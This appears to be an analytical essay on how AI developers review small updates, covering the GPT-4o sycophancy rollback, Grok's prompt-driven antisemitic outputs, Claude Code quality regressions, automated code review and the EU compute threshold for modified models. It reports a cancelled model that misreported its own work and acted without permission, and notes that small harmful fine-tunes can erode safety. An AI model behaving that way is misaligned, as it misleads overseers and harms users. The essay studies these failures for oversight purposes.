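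The previous version had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company didn't want to go back further and lose gains in math, science and coding. If reviewers compare each update only with the one before, they can approve a series of small changes that add up to a large one. Also comparing each update with an older, fixed version would make this drift easier to see.

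Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it probably doesn't explain most of the cases. But they show why a change in tone that seems minor to a reviewer can matter a great deal to some users.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

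- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to expert spot checks.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

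OpenAI did not announce the April update to GPT-4o more prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch."

OpenAI appears to have kept at least some of these promises. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, published in August 2026, reports safety results for an incremental update, including tests on mental health. *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before even OpenAI's own staff use it.

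OpenAI then faced a choice much like the one in April 2025, but this time it canceled the release of the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less prone to laziness but wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is good evidence that poor conduct can now outweigh improvements elsewhere, though these faults may have been easier to measure than a change in tone.

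Smaller changes have continued to cause problems. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected more flagged content. In January 2026, OpenAI lowered two settings for GPT-5.2's thinking time and unintentionally lowered a third, which it corrected 25 days later. The release notes cover each incident in a few sentences and don't describe the review either change received.

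### Grok, May 2025

Grok replies to posts on X, the social network that xAI owns, when users tag it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the bot's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that when a user asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song.

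The size of the edit is unknown. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI did not disclose exactly what had changed or who was responsible. An instruction about one topic could fit in a sentence or two.

The change got no review. xAI said it was unauthorized and that someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. Users and journalists on X soon noticed the strange replies and shared screenshots. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI gave no explanation for more than a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change. xAI also blamed the change for a later reply in which Grok doubted the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for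 chatbot introducing white genocide*.

Afterward, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. The last measure suggests that those systems did not catch the problem in May.

This was at least the second such bypass in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, an xAI co-founder blamed that incident on an employee's unapproved prompt change. Requiring review evidently wasn't enough while employees could still change the live prompt without it.

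### Grok, July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code that prepares the bot's input, and the new code unexpectedly added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. *Groks instructies*, which reproduces the company's full statement, lists 11 instructions. xAI did not say how long the code change was.

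xAI ran ablations and other experiments on the instructions to find the cause, and blamed three of them, totaling 55 words. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

A reviewer reading only the second instruction, to match the user's tone, might well approve it, because doing so is polite in a friendly conversation. But in a thread of extremist posts, it encourages the bot to sound like an extremist, especially if another instruction tells it not to worry about causing offense. xAI concluded that the three lines led Grok to put engaging users ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

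Removing one line at a time doesn't always reveal which lines are responsible. If a bot misbehaves only when three lines are all present, removing any one of them fixes it, so each looks like the sole cause. If any one of the three is enough by itself, removing a single line changes nothing, so none of them looks like a cause. Testing every combination of 11 lines would take 2¹¹, or 2,048, versions of the prompt, each run on many posts. xAI did not publish how many versions it tried or how often each one produced offensive replies.

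There are other reasons to be somewhat cautious about xAI's explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without users prompting them, which is hard to explain if Grok was only echoing extremist posts. xAI had also recently edited the prompt on purpose. The Irish Times (2025) reports that an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" appeared in the published prompt shortly before the antisemitic posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes another instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. These edits may have contributed, but xAI doesn't discuss them in its statement about the old instructions.

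A New York Times test provides independent evidence that short prompt edits can shift Grok's answers. The newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. The prompts had less effect on answers about subjects such as abortion and discrimination, where Grok still leaned left. The test measured political opinions, not antisemitism, so it can't show which instructions caused the July 8 posts.

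xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once, but it didn't switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off. The company also removed the obsolete code, restructured the system, and said it had added monitoring and checks before release.

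Publishing the prompts made some later fixes visible. Willison (2025) describes edits on July 15 that instructed Grok to base its answers on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and not to trust web pages about its identity. But publication would probably not have exposed the July 7 fault, because the program added the old instructions separately. Reviewers would have needed to see the complete text sent to the model.

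### Whether the changes got light review

The July update is the only one of the three that may support the claim that small changes get light review. xAI says its standard procedure is to test the underlying model, and then the complete bot with its system prompt and tools, on the kinds of users found on X. It didn't say whether the July 7 update went through these tests. Engineers may have skipped them because they weren't changing the model and didn't think they were changing the prompt. In that case, the review was light because the change seemed unlikely to affect behavior. If the tests did run, they didn't include the kind of thread that caused the trouble.

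A former xAI employee told The Irish Times that staff were changing Grok's views without sufficient safety testing. This fits the first possibility, but the employee was describing the company's general practice, not this update. In the same article, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann suggested that regression testing, which reruns a fixed set of tests after every change, could catch such errors. It would catch them only if the tests used the full text the model receives and included some hostile threads.

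OpenAI put the GPT-4o update through several kinds of tests, and some reviewers noticed a problem, so it is a poor example of light review. More of the same testing might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave users' approval more weight than its experts' doubts. OpenAI admits that it reviewed general behavior less rigorously than the safety risks it formally tracked, but that difference depended on the type of risk, not the size of the update. OpenAI's belief that the update was subtle affected how it announced the change, but there is no evidence that this belief reduced the testing.

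No reviewer saw the May edit to Grok, so more careful reading would not have helped, and the edit is not evidence of how closely reviewers examine small changes. The remedy for a bypass is to make it technically impossible to change the live prompt without approval.

Three incidents also can't show how often small changes go wrong, because companies publish detailed accounts only of visible failures. If one company makes 20 small updates and another makes 2,000, and each publishes two postmortems, the first has a failure rate 100 times as high, but the two would look equally careful to someone who read only the postmortems.

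OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o and withdrew one of them, but five updates are too few to establish how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The lack of a postmortem also doesn't mean that an update had little effect. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it couldn't yet say exactly how the model's answers had changed.

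xAI's published prompts could provide better evidence, because they include edits that caused no scandal. Researchers could put the 41 political questions, along with tests for hateful content, to the same model before and after each edit, and compare the shift in its answers with the number of words changed. This would show how well the length of a prompt edit predicts its effect. To learn whether short edits get less review, they would also need xAI's internal records of who examined each one and what tests it passed.

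## Three small changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic reviewed or tested three changes to Claude Code in early 2026, unlike xAI, which released one of its Grok prompt edits without any review. All three changes still made the product worse. In March and April, users complained that the tool had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on April 23, the causes were a lower default setting, a caching fault and a two-sentence addition to the system prompt. All three were in the software around the model, and the model's weights did not change.

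| Change | Shipped | Checks before release | How the fault came to light | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | Internal evaluations and testing | User complaints | April 7, after 34 days |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returns after an hour | March 26 | Several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, use by staff | User reports, then more than a week of investigation | April 10, after 15 days |
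| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 | Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations | Ablations on a broader set of evaluations | April 20, after 4 days |

The default setting is a single value, and the text of the length limit is 22 words long. Anthropic did not publish the length of the caching change.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. Its evaluations and its staff's use of the tool did not reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to staff using different builds from the public one.

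The decline was clearer in records of real work. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms it describes match hers.

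### The default effort setting

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. Anthropic set it to high by default when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users found that Claude occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program.

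Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made it easier to select a higher setting, but most people kept the default, so changing one value had a wide effect. The company later called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it.

The tests had correctly predicted a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much that loss mattered to users, which is w in the earlier formula for behavioral effect. A small average loss can also include a large loss on difficult work. If success on the hardest tenth of tasks fell from 60% to 40% and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only 2 percentage points, but people who use the tool mainly for hard problems would notice at once. Reading the diff more closely would not have helped, because the code did what its developers intended.

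### The caching fault

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, and discards the copy after a period of inactivity. If a user comes back after an hour, the model therefore has to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained that in a 900,000-token conversation, one message could then use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

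To save money, Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then keep everything as usual. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. Ten turns after a break, Claude could still see the edits it had made but not the reasons for most of them. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost even the reasoning from that task. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which probably made many sessions more expensive. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected.

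The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition few tests are likely to reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public build could miss it.

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The bug arose from the interaction of three systems (Claude Code's handling of conversations, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning), so a reviewer who saw only the diff lacked some of the information needed to recognize it.

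The back-test shows that someone could have found this bug by reading code. But several people and automated tools had already reviewed that code without catching it, and similar reviewers with the same information might well have missed it again. Anthropic did not report whether Opus 4.7 also found the bug without the extra repositories, so it is unclear how much the better model contributed and how much the extra code did. The result also concerns a single bug that the company already knew about, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would catch an unknown one or how many false alarms it would raise.

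A specific test would probably have been more reliable than another review. It could simulate an hour's break, send three messages, and check that the reasoning from the first was still present at the third. Someone would have had to foresee that the deletion might repeat, but the test would then work for a diff of any length.

### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail." Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

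During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the length limit in its next release.

The simplest explanation for the earlier result is that the original evaluations didn't include the kind of work that suffered. A drop this small is also hard to detect. If a model normally completes 70% of the 500 coding tasks in an evaluation, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points is hard to tell from chance. Making the drop twice the standard error would take about 1,900 tasks, or fewer if the two prompts were compared task by task.

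The ablation also had the advantage of comparing prompts that differed in only one line. Before the release, Anthropic was changing several things at once to suit a new model, and any improvements from the other changes could have hidden the damage from the length limit. Anthropic adds that the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% figure applies to that particular prompt, and the same line might do less harm in another.

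Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. If a lab runs 20 independent evaluations that each have a 5% chance of showing a drop by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Anthropic gave no margin of error for its result and did not name the evaluation, but the drop is less likely to be an accident because it appeared in both models. Removing the 22 words was sensible either way, since doing so had little downside.

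Anthropic didn't explain how the limit caused the damage. The text Claude writes between tool calls stays in the conversation and can serve as working notes, but 25 words may be too few to compare two possible causes of a bug. Unlike the limit on final responses, the limit between tool calls allowed no exceptions.

One Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. InfoQ treats this as confirmation that the limit remained. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise," don't match the withdrawn sentences, so they may come from other instructions.

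Adding 22 words to the prompt reduced quality, but a much larger edit to the same prompt apparently did no harm. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. In *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months*, Vonk (2026) recounts Cherny telling an audience in July that the old prompt wasn't broken and that the newer model no longer needed those instructions.

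The comparison is not entirely fair, because the deletion applied to newer models and the team used evaluations to choose what to remove. It still suggests that word count is a very poor guide to a prompt edit's effect. Vonk also reports that, for each new model, Cherny recommends deleting the whole prompt, using the product, and restoring a line only when the model repeatedly fails without it. This should reveal obvious failures, but someone using the tool would probably not recognize a 3% drop as a pattern.

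### How Anthropic's automated reviewer treats large and small changes

Anthropic's automated reviewer, Code Review, takes size into account. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 9, 2026), it sends a team of AI agents to examine each pull request. Large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper read, while trivial ones get a lightweight pass. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem. The system then checks the suspected bugs against how the code actually behaves and ranks those that remain by severity. The average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

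Anthropic was already running the system on nearly every pull request, and the share that received substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. It also published results by pull request size. The last column below shows the average number of findings divided by each group's size limit.

| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average findings | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
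| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 | Fewer than 7.5 |
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 | More than 10 |

The true difference is probably larger than these limits suggest. If the large pull requests averaged 2,000 lines and the small ones 20, the rates would be 3.75 and 25 findings per 1,000 lines.

Short and long changes did not get the same review, so the results don't establish that short changes have more faults per line. If the system searches long changes for more kinds of problem, it may miss a greater share of the faults in short ones, and the real gap would be wider than the measured one. But a long change may get more agents in total and fewer per line. If those agents overlook a greater share of its faults, the real gap would be narrower.

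The findings also include bugs that were already in the code. While reviewing a restructuring of the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Code Review found an old bug nearby that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another review in which the reviewer spent most of its effort on pre-existing code. These findings are useful, but dividing them by the number of changed lines makes little sense, because one old bug found beside a one-line edit counts as 1,000 findings per 1,000 lines.

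A fairer comparison would give every pull request the same set of agents and count only serious bugs that the change itself introduced. It would also need a check on accuracy that doesn't depend on engineers marking errors. Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it.

The average number of findings doesn't show how serious they are. In one case, an engineer changed a single line in a live service. Anthropic says the edit looked routine and was the kind that normally gets a quick approval. Code Review marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, which is how the service checks who is making a request. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have caught the problem alone.

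This is one of the few direct signs that people at an AI lab give short changes less attention. But it is a single example that Anthropic chose to promote a product, so it can't show how often quick approvals let serious faults through. The automated reviewer caught the fault even though how deeply it reviews a change depends partly on the change's size, but Anthropic doesn't report how many similar faults its lighter reviews have missed.

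### What Anthropic changed after the postmortem

Anthropic promised several changes to how it tests and releases Claude Code:

- It would run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to the system prompt, and continue to measure the effect of individual lines.
- It had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and would restrict instructions written for one model to that model.
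- More staff would use exactly the same build as the public.
- Code Review would get access to additional repositories.
- Any change that might make Claude less intelligent would get a longer trial period, broader evaluations and a gradual release.

The rule for prompts applies to edits of any size, so a two-word edit gets the same evaluations as a complete rewrite. This takes more work than testing only the long edits, but nobody has to guess which short ones are harmless. The rule for changes that might reduce intelligence still requires someone to predict which changes those are. Lowering the effort setting would clearly have qualified, but the caching change might not have, because its developers expected it to remove only reasoning that Claude no longer needed.

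By July, some of these measures were part of the team's routine. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published by Willison (2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar explained that a designated owner must approve any pull request that changes the system prompt. The team tests prompt edits on public and internal evaluations and is adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping partway through a job to ask whether to continue. It also uses different prompts for different models. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to the automated reviewer's test cases.

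### Asking what could go wrong

The team explained its approach more fully in October in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt). Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong with the change and which check is most likely to catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase.

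Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reads the diff without having seen the work that led to it. After the author opens a pull request, it goes through more automated tests, a bug review and a separate security review. In the bug review, several agents look for faults and others vote on whether each suspected fault is real. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes RADAR, Meta's system, which also lets some changes through without a human reviewer. Changes to some parts of Claude Code, including billing and the automatic updater, always need a person's approval. New features go to Anthropic's staff first, then gradually to the public, and the team can quickly switch them off.

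This approach would have called for a different check on each of the April faults. For the effort setting, the main uncertainty was whether users would accept slightly lower quality in return for speed, which a trial with some of them could have answered. The caching change needed a test of what happens several turns after a long break, and the length limit needed testing on a wider range of coding tasks. None of these checks mainly involves reading more lines. However, the approach works only if someone foresees the failure or the later stages catch what nobody foresaw.

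The choice of reviewer also matters. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer objects that every automated reviewer in the team's process is Claude, so they may all share the same blind spots even when they vote. Between September 20 and October 27, paddo's own logs recorded 51 reviews by another company's model of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of those reviews, the other model found at least one serious bug.

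These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and Claude had been reviewing at medium effort. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's back-test, in which changing the model and giving it more context revealed a fault that earlier reviews had missed. A system can also spend a lot of review effort without directing it well. According to paddo, one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight, after which the team set a limit of three.

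### Whether the remedies worked

The best available figures are encouraging but don't settle the question. Between June and September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. Users are affected by the total number of faults, so a lower share of reverts doesn't necessarily mean they had fewer problems.

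The comparison also starts in June, more than a month after the postmortem, and several other things changed over the summer. Anthropic released new models, which may have written better code. By July, an automated assistant was producing 65% of the product team's pull requests, many of which may have been simple bug fixes. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, and a fault handled this way might not count as a revert.

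The April remedies were most specific about prompt changes, but there is less evidence in that area. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt edit improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence," and said the team's tests did not cover everything. The successful removal of most of the prompt suggests the team can now manage a large edit, but it doesn't show that the tests would catch another small, harmful one.

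The revert rate can't show this either. Together, the three April faults would have added only a few reverts to a project that merges many pull requests, even though one of them lowered the default quality of Claude's work for 34 days.

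## Compute thresholds as triggers for review

Anthropic now runs the same evaluations on every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, however short. The European Union's rule for modified AI models instead depends on the size of the change. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, but many businesses fine-tune a model that someone else built, and the Act doesn't specify when such a business becomes a provider itself.

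Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a business that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

### The one-third criterion

The Commission treats the compute threshold as an indicator of a modification's effect. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to cause such a change.

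For modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of a fixed number, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other. This can make the rule stricter for people with less information. If a leading model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a modifier who knew this could use up to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ before crossing the threshold, while one who didn't would cross it at 3.3 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth as much.

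The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but no change to the one-third criterion.

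The criterion doesn't apply to a company that updates its own model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider does after the main pretraining run is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update would therefore not have counted as a new model, whatever its size. The provider must still keep its documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously.

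### How far a small fine-tune falls below the threshold

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on ten examples of 500 tokens each, and the model sees every example five times. Suppose also that the model's pretraining used 2 trillion tokens. The token counts and the number of passes are assumptions. For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

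where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. This gives:

- **Fine-tuning:** 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 25,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ operations
- **Pretraining:** 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² operations
- **One-third of pretraining:** about 2.8 × 10²² operations

The fine-tune's compute is below the threshold by a factor of roughly 27 million, so the 30% error that the guidelines allow in estimates makes no difference here.

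Because P is the same in both calculations, it cancels out, and the criterion compares only numbers of tokens. This modifier would have to train on about 667 billion tokens to cross the one-third threshold. The original model also falls slightly below 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose, so the provider's duties might not apply to it. A model with more pretraining would exceed that level, but the ten examples would then fall even further below the one-third threshold.

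Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can weaken the safety of a model this size more than fine-tuning on the entire harmless Dolly dataset. With examples of the same length and the same number of passes, fine-tuning on Dolly would use about 1,500 times as much compute, and the threshold would still be about 18,000 times higher than that.

A relative threshold also permits more training data as pretraining grows, so it has the same weakness as a percentage limit on poisoned documents.

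### Why the Commission chose compute

Compute is easy to use as a legal test. It combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which a developer can estimate from the formula above or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Developers have to reserve chips before a large training run, so they usually know in advance whether they will cross a threshold. The number of chips they used is also less open to dispute than whether a model's character has changed significantly.

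The threshold also spares small developers. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with a provider's obligations. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities and that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but it expects more to meet it as developers use more compute for modifications.

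The argument from burden is reasonable, because thousands of businesses fine-tune models for tasks such as sorting invoices, and full documentation from each of them would probably do little for safety. But Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, object that the threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially alter a model's risks. They add that a business may struggle to estimate the original compute without the developer's help.

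Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research center, propose measuring the change in behavior directly. A tester would score the original and modified models on several broad abilities, then add up the absolute differences:

d = Σ |original score − modified score|

If several updates each push an ability in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the original, so a regulator could notice when small updates amount to a large change. However, this formula would give a distance near zero for a model that kept the same abilities but became more willing to use them harmfully. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies but leave that to future work.

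They also consider compute as a proxy that is easier to measure, and conclude that regulators would need experiments to establish how well it predicts changes in behavior. The relationship probably depends on whether a change adds or removes abilities, because adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A high compute threshold may therefore work reasonably well for detecting major new abilities but poorly for detecting lost safeguards.

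The guidelines can in principle cover such cases, because the underlying test is still whether the change is significant. A ten-example fine-tune that removed a leading model's refusals might qualify as a significant change in systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A business that relied on the FAQ would reasonably conclude that fine-tuning on ten examples didn't make it a provider.

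### Duties that still apply below the threshold

A modifier below the threshold may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, the finished product built around a model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that obligations can apply to the model and the system separately, and to different companies. The makers of a chatbot, for example, must design it to tell people they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. The Act's bans also apply regardless of the amount of training. They include a new ban on systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

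The system's purpose matters too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a system designed for low-risk use that someone repurposes for a high-risk area. Under the Act, that person can become the provider of a high-risk system without training the model any further. Most of the high-risk duties start in December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products start in August 2028.

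Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company changes the prompts and supplies customers' documents but doesn't retrain the model, and it concluded that it was not the model's provider. Editing a prompt uses no training compute, so no prompt edit could cross the one-third threshold, even one as damaging as the edits to Grok's prompt.

Exceeding the threshold doesn't necessarily lead to much testing either. For most models, the modifier's duties as a new provider mainly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and they cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

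### What prompts AI companies to retest their models

Early versions of AI companies' own safety frameworks used similar size rules. These frameworks describe how a company tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it does if a model becomes dangerous enough. The rules were based on effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in training methods.

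| Company | Early triggers based on compute or time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| OpenAI (2023) | Twofold increase in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |

The different multiples suggest that nobody knew how much extra compute made a model dangerous. Time limits were meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools that add little compute.

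Anthropic had trouble with triggers based on both elapsed time and scale. According to Anthropic (2026), the company completed one round of evaluations three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed with a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, and that it couldn't confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

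In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to center on Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models together. A May revision refined the rules for "off-cycle updates" on individual models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the Risk Reports. Anthropic therefore reports on a regular cycle and can also respond between reports when one model changes the risk assessment.

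OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework changed the trigger for review from compute to capability. It covers new frontier models and AI agents that substantially advance what the company's systems can do. It also covers incremental updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and deployment changes that make earlier safety findings unreliable, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision similarly calls for further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

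Capability triggers are closer to behavioral effect than compute triggers are, but they are harder to apply because a company has to test an update to find out whether it is more capable. OpenAI's provision for unexpected gains, for example, works only if someone is looking for them. A company therefore needs a quick set of tests for every update and a fuller set for those that stand out.

These triggers also respond mainly to gains in ability. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more flattering, and the harmful fine-tunes made models more compliant, but neither change necessarily made a model better at science or coding. A company could follow its framework exactly and still find no reason for a new catastrophic-risk assessment. It would then have to rely on its ordinary release tests to catch such changes.

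### How the FDA treats changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires review of changes to medical devices based on their potential effect. Many devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. Changing one number in a program that calculates drug doses could require a new clearance, while a long rewrite of its help pages might not.

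The word "could" means the maker has to judge the change before patients encounter it. This takes more expertise than counting operations, and two competent engineers may disagree. It also burdens makers of AI-enabled devices, who may want to retrain them often as new data arrive.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalized in December 2024, describes a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

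1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results the device must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases and raises no more false alarms than before. The plan would let the company release a retrained version without another submission if it meets both conditions, but not if it fails either one, however few images the company added.

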